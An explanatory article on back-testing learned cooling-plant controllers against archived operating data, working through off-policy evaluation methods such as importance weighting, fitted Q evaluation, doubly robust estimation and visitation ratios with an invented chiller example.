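# Back-testing learned control policies on archived operating data

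## What does it mean to back-test a learned controller?

Back-testing means trying out a model or decision rule on past records before anyone relies on it. Banks back-test their models of trading losses, and oceanographers run wave models on old storms to check whether the predicted waves match the recorded ones. Engineers can do something similar with a controller, the program that sets how hard the machines in a plant work. When a learning algorithm has built a new controller from a plant's operating records, engineers can look for its faults using those same records, without the risk of overheating a building or spoiling a product.

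A controller is harder to back-test than a forecast because its output changes the plant. The archive contains the results of the old controller's decisions, so it shows what follows from the new controller's decisions only where the two agree.

### The plant and its archive

A large building often gets its cooling from a chiller plant, which makes cold water, pumps it around the building to pick up heat, and releases the heat outdoors, usually through a cooling tower. Sensors report temperatures, water flow and which machines are running. Operators and software control the plant mostly through setpoints, which are target values. For example, a chiller with a setpoint of 6 °C adjusts its cooling output until the water leaving it is at 6 °C.

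*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, restaurants and flats. In both, a rule-based program, known in the trade as the Sequence of Operations, switched the machines on and off and issued the setpoints. An existing controller is whatever ran the plant in the past, whether a program like that one, a simple feedback loop, or a person at a panel. The archive records the readings, action and outcome at each step of that period.

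The candidate controller is the learned one, which has not yet run the plant. Research papers usually call the existing controller the "behaviour policy" and the candidate the "target policy". Luo and colleagues trained neural networks on operating records to predict energy use from the readings and the settings. Every five minutes, their controller generated about 100,000 allowed combinations of settings and discarded those for which the networks predicted a breach of an operating limit. It then usually sent the plant the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after allowing a margin for the networks' uncertainty.

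### State, action, cost, policy and value

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind controllers of this kind, the state, $s_t$, is the set of readings at time step $t$. In the two cooling plants, it was about fifty numbers, refreshed every five minutes. These readings describe the plant's actual state only partially, since no set of sensors captures everything. The action, $a_t$, is what the controller does in response, in this case choosing twelve settings, some of them setpoints and others on-off switches.

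The reward, $r_t$, is a single number that grades the step. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy the plant consumed in those five minutes. Process engineers tend to use a cost instead, $c_t = -r_t$, which the controller should keep low. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives energy use and distance from a setpoint as examples. Rewards need careful design. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) designed one for hotel cooling valves that weighs room comfort, energy and how far the valve moves. They gave no bonus for using less energy than a target level, because a valve that stayed shut would have earned it while the rooms grew hot.

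A policy, $\pi$, is the rule a controller follows. For each state $s$, it gives either an action or a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each possible action $a$. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic. A deterministic controller always produces the same action from the same readings, so that action has probability 1 and every other action has probability 0.

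The value of a policy is the total cost (or reward) to expect from running it over a stated period of $T$ steps:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right]$$

This is the total cost over the period with $\pi$ in charge, averaged over all the ways the period could have gone, given the weather, the occupants and chance. Dividing by $T$ gives an average cost per step, which is often more convenient. Many authors also apply a discount factor to later costs. Ali and colleagues use 0.98 per five-minute step, which halves the weight of a cost after roughly three hours.

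The subscript $\pi$ on the expectation means that the average is over the states and costs that arise when $\pi$ controls the system. This is a problem for a candidate controller because nobody has recorded any such states or costs.

### A cooling plant with invented numbers

In a fictitious example, a plant has 1,000 recorded hours. In 600 of them the cooling load, the rate at which the plant had to remove heat from the building, was below 500 kW, and in the other 400 it was above. The only action is choosing a chilled-water setpoint of 6 or 8 °C. At low load the existing controller set 8 °C in a random tenth of the hours and 6 °C in the rest. At high load it always set 6 °C.

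| Cooling load | Setpoint | Hours in the archive | Mean energy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 kW | 6 °C | 540 | 100 kWh |
| Below 500 kW | 8 °C | 60 | 90 kWh |
| Above 500 kW | 6 °C | 400 | 200 kWh |
| Above 500 kW | 8 °C | 0 | no record |

Over the whole archive, the existing controller used an average of (540 × 100 + 60 × 90 + 400 × 200) / 1,000 = 139.4 kWh an hour. A plain average is enough to estimate its value because this controller ran the plant when the data were recorded.

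Chillers generally need less power to make water at 8 °C than at 6 °C, which would explain the lower figure in the 60 hours. Two candidate controllers extend that saving. Candidate A sets 8 °C at low load and 6 °C at high load, while candidate B always sets 8 °C.

The example is much simpler than a real building. It has only two classes of load, and the setpoint in one hour does not affect the load in the next. In practice, warmer water may remove less heat from the rooms, so on a hot afternoon they are still warm an hour later and the load is higher.

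### Replay and the closed loop

The simplest back-test is replay, which feeds the archived readings to the candidate one row at a time and records the action it recommends. In the invented plant, candidate A matches the recorded setpoint in 460 hours (the 60 low-load hours at 8 °C and all 400 high-load hours) and differs in 540. Candidate B matches it in only 60 hours and differs in 940. An operator can see from this that candidate B would run warmer water in every high-load hour, and may decide not to test it further.

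On real equipment the comparison can go further. Ali and colleagues measure how far the valve position their controller recommends is from the recorded one. When the two differ by five percentage points or more, they also measure how often the difference is in the physically sensible direction. A team can catch large faults this way without moving any valves. In a sixty-day replay, one version of their controller, which kept learning during the replay, drifted 49 to 90 points away from the existing controller's valve positions.

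Replay cannot show how a plant would have responded to a candidate's recommendations. Suppose the archive has an hour with a load of 300 kW, a setpoint of 6 °C and energy use of 100 kWh, and candidate A recommends 8 °C for that hour. The 100 kWh was measured at 6 °C. On a real plant, the readings in the next row also depend on the 6 °C setpoint, but replay feeds them to the candidate whatever it recommended. Even over a month of replay, the candidate's recommendations never affect the readings it receives.

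When a learned controller runs a plant, its actions change the readings, and those readings lead to its next actions. Engineers call this a closed loop. Replaying archived data breaks the loop. For example, replay supplies a learned driving system with camera footage from a human's trip. If the system steers a little towards the kerb, the next frame still shows the car in mid-lane, because that is where the human had it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, notes that comparison with logged driving cannot measure how well a system recovers from its own mistakes.

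Shadow running has the same limit. Since September 2026 Ali and colleagues have run a controller alongside 104 hotel cooling units, logging its recommendations without acting on them. The readings are fresh, but the existing controller still produces them. The team argues that replay can establish that a controller is fit to take control, but that only a pilot in which it works the valves can establish that it does better. Even the claim of fitness seems a little strong, because recommendations that look sensible one at a time may still swing back and forth once each one affects the next reading. Ali and colleagues guard against some of this with a fixed rule, independent of the replay, that no command may move a valve by more than ten points per step.

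### Why a forecast is easier to test

A forecasting model is easier to back-test than a controller. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to split the series in time, fit the model to the earlier part, and score its forecasts against the later part. A single split can mislead, since an outlier or a sudden shift in level may make a poor model look good, so forecasters move the dividing date forward and repeat the process. Bank supervisors apply the same principle. In 1996 the Basle Committee, which sets their international standards, described back-testing as a comparison of actual trading results with the model's risk measures, and allowed for a grey area in which the result is inconclusive.

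Back-testing a forecast works because the outcome does not depend on the forecast. Tuesday's rain would have fallen whatever a model predicted, so we can use Tuesday's record to score any weather model.

Forecasting is different when the quantity being forecast depends on somebody's decisions. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how much stock would arrive at a large retailer's warehouses under a new ordering policy. Scoring the forecasts was easy because the new policy had already run, so they could be compared with its recorded results without correcting for a change of policy. Training was harder. A model trained only on records of earlier ordering policies had higher error than the same model given simulated runs of the new policy, by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in one deployment and 12.5 to 18.7 in the other.

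The archive holds no results for a candidate controller, so its value must be estimated using only historical data that another policy generated. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) call this problem off-policy evaluation in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Its methods reweight the old records, fit models to them, or do both.

Accurate forecasts of a plant's next readings may not be enough reason to trust a controller that does well inside the forecasting model. In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a simulated tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They fitted models to four kinds of data set, trained controllers inside the models, and ran those controllers in the reference simulator that had produced the data. The model with the smallest forecasting error (0.381 on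 their scale) yielded a controller that lasted 90.5% of the run on average, while a model with nearly twice the error (0.708) yielded one that lasted 99.0%. Each figure comes from a single trained controller, so the order of the two could be luck.

Some control problems can be back-tested almost as directly as forecasts. A variable is exogenous if the controller cannot affect it, like the outdoor temperature, and endogenous if it can, like the temperature of the water in the pipes. If everything uncertain is exogenous and the rest can be calculated with known formulas, old records can test any policy. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola et al., 2022) used this approach for stock ordering at Amazon, assuming that the company's orders did not influence demand, prices or delivery times. Stock on hand is then the previous stock plus deliveries minus sales, which can be recalculated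 for any ordering rule. The old policy still affected the data, because recorded sales fell short of demand when an item sold out. The paper reconstructed the missing demand from visits to the product's web page.

The invented cooling plant has half of this structure. Its loads come from outside, so the same 1,000 hours of load would have occurred under any controller. But its energy use can't be calculated from a known formula, so it has to come from the archive, which has no entry for 8 °C at high load.

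### Enough data, gaps and sensor errors

Whatever method produces the score, its value depends on whether the archive has enough data, where the gaps are, and how much sensor errors matter. All three questions came up at the plants in Luo and colleagues' work.

The records from the existing controller covered less than a year. A row every five minutes comes to about 300 rows a day, but neighbouring rows are nearly alike, and an archive that short cannot cover two summers. Older rows also become outdated, because dirt builds up in a chiller's heat exchanger and a cleaning then restores its efficiency overnight. In the invented plant, the case for candidate A rests entirely on 60 hours. Whether 60 is enough depends on how much energy use varies from one such hour to the next, which the averages in the table do not show.

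Coverage is the degree to which an archive contains the situations and actions that the candidate would produce, and even a large archive can have gaps in it. The existing controller in the real plants was deterministic, and many of its settings never changed in the record. Luo and colleagues found that a model trained on such data would often ignore the settings and predict from the other readings, yet its error on the old data still looked good. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls coverage the gatekeeper in learning from fixed records, because the learner inherits it from the old policy and cannot improve it. Candidate A stays within combinations that the invented archive contains. Candidate B would spend 400 of the 1,000 hours in a coverage gap, and ten more years under the same controller would not add any hours at 8 °C and high load.

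Archived data can contain sensor errors that are not marked as errors. When only one chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the common supply pipe should agree closely. In the records of Luo and colleagues they sometimes did not, and a recalibration at one point made the readings jump. If the load meter in the invented plant reads 5% low, an hour with a true load of 520 kW appears as 494 kW, and candidate A recommends 8 °C for a high-load hour, a combination for which no record exists. The error also puts that hour among the low-load hours in the archive, where its higher energy use would raise the average for 6 °C and make the saving from 8 °C look larger than it is.

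## How can old records score a controller that never ran?

The archive contains results for many of the individual actions a candidate controller would take, even though the candidate itself never ran. In the invented cooling plant, candidate A sets 8 °C whenever the load is low, and the existing controller did the same in 60 of its 600 low-load hours. Several estimators can use such records without a model of how the plant responds.

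### Weighting single records

An archive contains too many examples of some actions and too few of others, compared with what the candidate would have done. Importance sampling corrects the proportions. With $\mu$ for the existing controller and $\pi$ for the candidate, the importance weight of a recorded step is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A weight of 10 means that, given the same readings, the candidate would take the recorded action ten times as often as the existing controller did, so the record has to stand in for ten. A weight of 0 means that the candidate would never take that action, and the record drops out. If one step has no effect on the next, the estimated cost per step is the average of the weighted costs over all $n$ records:

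$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\, c_i$$

The invented plant is such a case, and its weights are easy to work out by hand.

| Load and setpoint | Hours | Mean energy | Existing controller's probability | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 6 °C | 540 | 100 kWh | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, 8 °C | 60 | 90 kWh | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| High, 6 °C | 400 | 200 kWh | 1 | 1 | 0 |

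For candidate A, each of the 60 hours at 8 °C counts ten times, so together they represent all 600 low-load hours. The estimate is (60 × 10 × 90 + 400 × 1 × 200) / 1,000 = 134 kWh an hour. The existing controller used 139.4, so A would save 5.4 kWh an hour, or about 4%.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the recording period were repeated many times, the estimates would average out to A's true value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) states that this requires the existing controller to have given a probability above zero to every action the candidate might take in the same situation.

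Candidate B breaks the condition at high load, so those 400 hours get weight 0. Only the 60 hours at 8 °C are left, and the estimate is 60 × 10 × 90 / 1,000 = 54 kWh an hour. B uses more than that even in the hours when it uses the least energy.

A common variant, self-normalised weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. A's estimate stays the same because its weights add up to 1,000. B's weights add up to 600, so its estimate rises from 54 to 54,000 / 600 = 90 kWh. The new estimate looks more sensible but is no better supported, because the archive has no evidence about B in the 400 high-load hours. The estimate of 54 effectively assumes that B uses no energy in those hours, while the estimate of 90 assumes that it uses as much as in low-load hours.

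The plain score for B depends on which consumption level the engineer treats as zero. Suppose the archive listed each hour's saving relative to 200 kWh instead of its consumption. The 60 hours would each show a saving of 110 kWh, the weighted average would be 66 kWh, and B's consumption would come out at 200 − 66 = 134 kWh, the same as A's. The score changes because the missing hours now count as 200 kWh each instead of zero, although the plant and the controller are the same.

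Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, describe the common mistake of treating a missing action as a rare one. If an action is rare, the weights are large and the estimate is noisy, and capping the weights helps but adds some bias. If the action is missing, there is no weight to cap, and the data cannot determine the value, however many rows the archive has.

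Weighting also requires the correct probabilities for the existing controller's choices. If an engineer believed that the controller had chosen 8 °C in a twentieth of the low-load hours instead of a tenth, the 60 records would get weight 20 and A's estimate would jump to 188 kWh. The choice of action must also not depend on anything that affects energy use but is missing from the archive. Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, list this among the usual assumptions as "no hidden confounders". For example, an operator might have chosen 8 °C on dry days, when cooling towers work well, but the archive might not include humidity. Energy use in the 60 hours would then be low partly because of the weather, and the weighted estimate would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the setpoint.

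### Why weights multiply over a run

On a real plant, today's setpoint affects tomorrow's readings, so an estimator has to account for the sequence of actions that led to each reading. The most direct way is to weight whole runs. A run is an unbroken stretch of operation, such as a day or a production batch, and its weight is the product of the weights of all its steps:

$$\hat V_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\rho_t^i\Big)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t^i$$

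Here $n$ is the number of runs and $T$ the number of steps in each. Per-step weighting is a little more economical. A cost at noon cannot depend on what the controller did at three o'clock, so the noon cost gets only the weights up to noon. With $\rho_{0:t}$ for the product of the weights from step 0 to step $t$,

$$\hat V_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\rho_{0:t}^i\, c_t^i \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{norm}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\sum_i \rho_{0:t}^i\, c_t^i}{\sum_i \rho_{0:t}^i}$$

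The formula on the right is the self-normalised version, which divides at each step by the total remaining weight. It has a small bias that disappears as the archive grows, and its estimates usually vary less.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes out every weight for a log of twelve runs, in each of which a bus-engine owner decides four times whether to keep or replace an engine. The existing policy tossed a coin each time, while the candidate follows a fixed rule. Each decision therefore has weight 2 if it matches the rule and 0 if it does not, and a run that matches all four times has weight 16. Only one run did, so the whole-run estimate is that run's return times 16, divided by 12. This gives 2.97, compared with a true value of 2.05. Per-step weighting, which could use the opening decisions of five runs, gave 1.84, and the self-normalised version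 gave 2.22.

Longer runs make this much worse. Of forty simulated logs with ten decisions per run, 21 had no matching run left at some point, so the self-normalised estimate was undefined (zero divided by zero).

Matching does not have to be all-or-nothing for the weights to get out of hand. Rawat also simulated a home-visiting programme in which a counsellor decides in each period whether a family gets an extra visit. The existing policy and the candidate both gave each choice a reasonable probability in every situation, and no single step could have a weight above 1.8. Rawat computed the variance of the whole-run weight exactly:

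| Steps in the run | Variance of the whole-run weight | Variance of the visitation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.27 |
| 32 | 73,000 | 2.92 |
| 64 | 5,800,000,000 | 6.28 |

(The right-hand column belongs to a method that avoids the products, described below.) The variance grows by a factor of about 1.43 with every step. If the step weights are independent and alike, Chen and colleagues show that the mean square of the whole-run weight is

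$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho_{0:T-1}^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho^2]\big)^{T}$$

When the coverage condition holds, the mean weight is 1, so the mean square of a single weight is above 1 unless the two controllers are identical. Raised to the power $T$, that mean square grows exponentially with $T$. At one decision every five minutes, as in the cooling plants of Luo and colleagues, 64 steps take less than five and a half hours.

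This problem may not be visible in the archive. When Rawat estimated the same variances from 100,000 simulated runs, the estimate for 64 steps came out below the one for 32, which is impossible for the true values. Nearly all the variance comes from runs with enormous weights, which are so rare that none appeared in the sample. A standard error computed from the weighted records in the usual way can therefore be small even when the estimate is worthless.

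In the invented plant, a typical day has about 14 low-load hours. The existing controller would match candidate A in all 14 with probability 0.1^14, or once in a hundred trillion days, so whole-day weighting would give A a weight of zero on every day in any realistic archive and a score of 0 kWh. The earlier figure of 134 was possible only because the setpoint in that plant does not affect later loads, so each hour can be treated as a separate run.

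### Fitted Q evaluation

Jiang and Xie use a simple example to show what information is lost when weights are multiplied over a whole run. A system has one state and two actions, and the existing controller picks between them with equal probability. A modest amount of data is enough to estimate the cost of each action, and therefore of any fixed sequence of actions. Yet the whole-run weight of a deterministic candidate is either 0 or 2 to the power of the number of steps. The weighting treats each sequence of actions as separate, even though they all pass through the same state.

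Fitted Q evaluation takes advantage of the shared states. Its central object is the Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the candidate make every decision after that. This cost equals the immediate cost plus the cost of carrying on from the next state, where the candidate chooses the action. So the Q-function can be built up by repeated regression on the recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a cost and the next state $s'$:

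$$Q_k = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(s_i,a_i) - \big[c_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s_i', \pi(s_i'))\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of functions the regression can fit, such as all linear functions of the readings or all neural networks of a certain shape, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The procedure starts with $Q_0 = 0$, so the first regression learns the cost of one step. The second regression learns the cost of two steps. Its target is the recorded cost plus the first regression's prediction for the next state, with the candidate's action filled in. After enough rounds, averaging $Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over typical starting states gives the candidate's value.

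The method doesn't multiply weights together. It also doesn't need the existing controller's action probabilities, which is convenient if a person ran the plant, and it can learn from rows where the recorded action differs from the candidate's.

For candidate A, one round of regression on the invented archive is enough to estimate the energy use per hour, because the hours do not affect each other. The regression gives 90 kWh for low load at 8 °C and 200 kWh for high load at 6 °C, so the weighted average is again 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 200 = 134 kWh.

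To score B, the regression has to estimate consumption at 8 °C under high load, and the estimate depends on the form of the regression. If it assumes that the setpoint adds or subtracts a fixed number of kWh, it carries the 10 kWh saving over to high load, predicts 190, and scores B at 130. If it assumes that the setpoint changes consumption by a fixed percentage, it predicts 180 and scores B at 126. Both regressions reproduce every average in the archive exactly, and both rank B above A. But B uses less than A only if a high-load hour at 8 °C uses less than 200 kWh, and nobody has measured one. This problem is harder to notice with a regression, which gives a plausible score, than with a weighting method, which gives a suspicious one.

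The repetition brings a problem of its own. As Jiang and Xie recount, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that the procedure can diverge even with unlimited data, exact regression and a family that contains the true Q-function. Two states are enough to see how. Suppose that every step costs nothing and that the system always moves to the second state, whichever state it is in. The true value is zero everywhere. Let the family have one adjustable number, $\theta$, and predict $\theta$ for the first state and $2\theta$ for the second, so that $\theta = 0$ is exactly right. If the archive contains both states equally often, the regression minimises

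$$(\theta - 2\gamma\theta_{k-1})^2 + (2\theta - 2\gamma\theta_{k-1})^2$$

which gives $\theta_k = \tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\,\theta_{k-1}$. With a discount factor of 0.98, each round multiplies the error by 1.176, and after thirty rounds it is about 130 times as large as at the start. Half the archive's rows come from the first state, which the system leaves at once and never visits again, and the fit there spoils the fit in the second state.

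To rule this out, theorists usually assume Bellman completeness. For every function in the family, the immediate cost plus that function's discounted prediction for the next state must, on average, also be a function in the family. Jiang and Xie point out that a richer family may violate this demanding assumption more than a smaller one, because every added function brings a new requirement. In ordinary regression, by contrast, an engineer whose model is too simple can switch to a richer one. Steier notes that Bellman completeness can rarely be checked in practice. He offers a diagnostic for linear models, which looks for prediction errors on held-out data that grow with the length of the run, but it requires data from a controller acting at random.

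One could try to avoid the repeated rounds by searching directly for the function $Q$ that minimises the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and $c + \gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$. This gives biased answers when the plant is partly random, because the archive contains only one next state for each row. The squared gap then includes the chance variation in $s'$, and the search can reduce the gap by making $Q$ flatter than it should be. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* that fitted Q evaluation removes this bias by holding the previous round's function fixed. In their tests, the bias was particularly strong when the candidate was close to the controller that had produced the data, which an engineer would expect to be the easy case.

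More recent work tries to avoid assuming Bellman completeness. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that the assumption is unnecessary if the archive consists of whole runs rather than separate transitions and covers the candidate well, and the value functions are linear in known features. Plant archives usually consist of unbroken runs, but few people could confirm that the value functions meet the linearity condition.

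### Doubly robust estimation

A regression can be biased and a weighted average can be noisy. The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single step,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat Q(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + \rho_i\big(c_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The term in round brackets is the regression's error on a record. For longer runs, the same correction applies at every step, working backwards from the end of the run:

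$$\hat V_t = \hat Q(s_t,\pi(s_t)) + \rho_t\big(c_t + \gamma\hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Suppose the regression wrongly predicts 95 kWh instead of 90 for low load at 8 °C, and is right elsewhere. On its own it would score candidate A at 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 200 = 137. The 60 relevant records each have an error of −5 and a weight of 10, so the correction is −3 and the estimate returns to 134. Now suppose the regression is right but the engineer has the wrong probabilities, so the 60 records get a weight of 20. The errors average zero, so the correction is zero whatever the weight, and the estimate is again 134. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the regression or the probabilities are right.

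For candidate B, the correction has no effect at high load, where it is most needed. The high-load records have weight 0, so the regression's prediction for 8 °C at high load enters the score uncorrected. Predictions of 190 and 180 give doubly robust estimates of 130 and 126, the same as the regression alone.

Being right on average also differs from being close in any one case. Rawat tested this on the home-visiting simulation with 500 runs of 16 steps, by spoiling the Q-function, the probabilities, or both:

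| Method | Q-function | Probabilities | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | right | right | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | right | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | right | wrong | +0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | wrong | +1.71 | 7.86 |
| Regression only | right | not used | +0.00 | 0.21 |
| Regression only | wrong | not used | +0.38 | 0.41 |
| Per-step weighting | not used | right | −0.06 | 1.14 |
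| Per-step weighting | not used | wrong | +79.12 | 86.68 |

The doubly robust estimates have almost no average error as long as one ingredient is right. But with wrong probabilities, a single estimate is typically off by more than 6 (typical errors here are root mean squares over 500 repetitions). Even with both ingredients right, it is typically further off than the regression with the spoiled Q-function. An engineer has one archive and gets one estimate, so the typical error matters more than the average error. How far this applies to a plant depends on how wrong the plant's Q-function is, and Rawat chose a moderate error for his.

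### Weighting by how often each controller visits a state

Whole-run and per-step weighting multiply weights together because they account for the entire history that led to a reading. If the readings capture everything relevant about the plant, that history is unnecessary. It is enough to know how often the plant would be in each state under the candidate controller and how often it was in that state in the archive.

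Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, in which the candidate would be in state $s$ and take action $a$, and let $d^D(s,a)$ be the share of the archive's rows with that combination. The visitation ratio, which many papers call the occupancy or density ratio, is

$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

and the candidate's average cost per step is the archive's average cost after weighting each row by $\omega$:

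$$\bar V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\omega(s,a)\, c(s,a)\big]$$

If the existing controller's probabilities depend only on the current state, $\omega$ is the product of two factors, the ratio of the times the two controllers spend in $s$ and the ordinary importance weight of $a$. In the invented plant, no controller affects the loads, so the first factor is 1 and $\omega$ takes the values 10, 0 and 1 used to calculate A's score of 134.

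The calculation changes if the setpoint affects the load. Suppose A's warmer water left some heat in the rooms, raising high-load hours from 40% to 45% of the total. Each high-load record would then need a weight of 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.125, and each low-load record at 8 °C a weight of 10 × 0.55 / 0.60 = 9.17. A's estimate becomes 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 200 = 139.5 kWh, so the saving disappears. The 45% is hard to estimate because A has never run.

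The ratio can still be estimated because the time the candidate spends in a state must equal the time from runs that start there plus the time from arrivals from other states, and the archive records which states follow which. Rawat's simulation uses the recorded transitions to carry the estimated distribution of states forward one step at a time. The right-hand column of the variance table above is for this ratio.

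Jiang and Xie derive a matching guarantee for a method closely related to fitted Q evaluation. The error bound grows with the square root of the largest visitation ratio, and that ratio is 2 for any run length in their example with one state and two actions.

In most plants, there are too many states to tabulate, so the ratio must come from a family of functions. Established methods search for a ratio that keeps the balance when tested against a second family of functions, called critics. The critics must be rich enough to detect any imbalance, a requirement much like Bellman completeness. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, do without critics. Their method starts from a guess at the ratio, then repeatedly moves the weighted archive one step forward under the candidate, mixes in the starting states, and fits a new ratio to the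 result. They use relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, both to fit each new ratio and to measure the distance between the guess and the true ratio. Each exact round multiplies that distance by at most $\gamma$. If the family contains the true ratio, the fitting does not undo this progress, so errors cannot build up as they did in the example with two states.

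Their method doesn't need the existing controller's probabilities, and it can fit the ratio with gradient-boosted trees or neural networks. It still needs full coverage, and the analysis assumes that the ratio is above zero for everything in the archive. A deterministic candidate technically breaks this assumption. For A, the ratio is exactly zero in the 540 low-load hours at 6 °C, although a fitted ratio can get arbitrarily close to zero.

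For archives with gaps, van der Laan and Kallus propose a variant that counts rewards only up to the first uncovered combination of state and action. When rewards are never negative, this gives a cautious lower bound on the candidate's value. Energy use, however, should be low, so leaving out part of it makes the candidate look better than it is. B's score of 54 kWh is a lower bound of this kind, so B would use at least that much energy.

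The ratio can also improve fitted Q evaluation. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) weights each row of the regression by an estimated visitation ratio, so the fit is best where the candidate spends its time. In the two-state example that diverges, a candidate that starts in the first state spends 2% of its discounted time there and 98% in the second. With those weights, each round multiplies the error by 0.985 instead of 1.176, so the error shrinks toward zero. The paper's error bound includes the product of the error in the weights and the error from lacking completeness, so accurate weights reduce the effect of lacking completeness.

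Rawat compared seven estimators on the home-visiting simulation. The first column lists errors for 2,000 runs of 16 steps. The second lists errors as a proportion of the true value for 500 runs of 64 steps.

| Estimator | Typical error, 16 steps | Relative error, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Regression only | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Visitation ratio | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Doubly robust, self-normalised | 0.34 | 0.21 |
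| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 1.24 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Per-step weighting | 0.60 | 2.06 |
| Whole-run weighting | 1.56 | 2.85 |

The simulation has only five states, so the regression could store a separate number for every state and action, which guarantees Bellman completeness. It also recorded the full state, which a plant's sensors never do. Fitted Q evaluation and visitation ratios both rely on having the full state. If a chiller's heat exchanger is dirty and no sensor shows it, two hours with identical readings can have quite different costs and consequences, but both methods will treat them as the same. Whole-run weighting has high variance, but it remains valid with incomplete readings, provided that the existing controller did not act on the missing information.

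### Plants with deterministic controllers

The invented plant is easier to evaluate than most real ones because its existing controller picked 8 °C at random in a tenth of the low-load hours. Most industrial controllers are deterministic, so any step at which the candidate departs from them gets weight 0. Bloor and colleagues see this determinism as a basic obstacle to off-policy evaluation in the process industries.

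Without the random tenth, the existing controller would always have set 6 °C, and candidate A would have weight 0 in all 600 low-load hours and weight 1 in the 400 high-load hours. Plain weighting would score it at 80 kWh and self-normalised weighting at 200, so it would look either far better or far worse than the existing controller, which would have used 140 kWh. A doubly robust estimate would rely on the regression's guess for low load at 8 °C. As Bloor and colleagues say, the refined versions of weighting reduce variance but don't solve this problem. The only steps with any weight are those on which the two controllers agree, and they show how the existing controller performs.

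The weights can look valid on such a plant when they are not. An engineer who does not know the old control rule might estimate its probabilities from the archive and find that at a load of 480 kW the setpoint was sometimes 6 °C and sometimes 8 °C. This may look random when the rule also depended on a reading that nobody stored. The estimated probabilities are then above zero and the formula can be computed, but the unrecorded reading is a hidden confounder.

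Continuous settings cause a related difficulty even when the existing controller does vary them. If the setpoint can be any number and the candidate wants exactly 7.3 °C, the archive will almost surely contain no hour at exactly 7.3. Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies*, show that the ratio of probabilities does not exist in this case, and that ordinary weighting and doubly robust estimation both fail. Their remedy is to accept near misses. A kernel $K$, a bump-shaped function of width $h$, gives a recorded action more weight the closer it lies to the candidate's:

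$$\rho_t^{h} = \frac{1}{h}\,K\!\left(\frac{a_t - \pi(s_t)}{h}\right)\frac{1}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A wider kernel uses more records but blurs the difference between 7.3 °C and 7.8 °C. With several settings, the kernel's shape also matters, because half a degree of water temperature and half a per cent of pump speed may have very different effects. In *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024) learn from the data which differences between actions to tolerate. They use the kernel when estimating the Q-function, which avoids multiplying weights over successive steps. A kernel helps when the archive has actions near the candidate's, but not when the setpoint stayed at 6 °C throughout.

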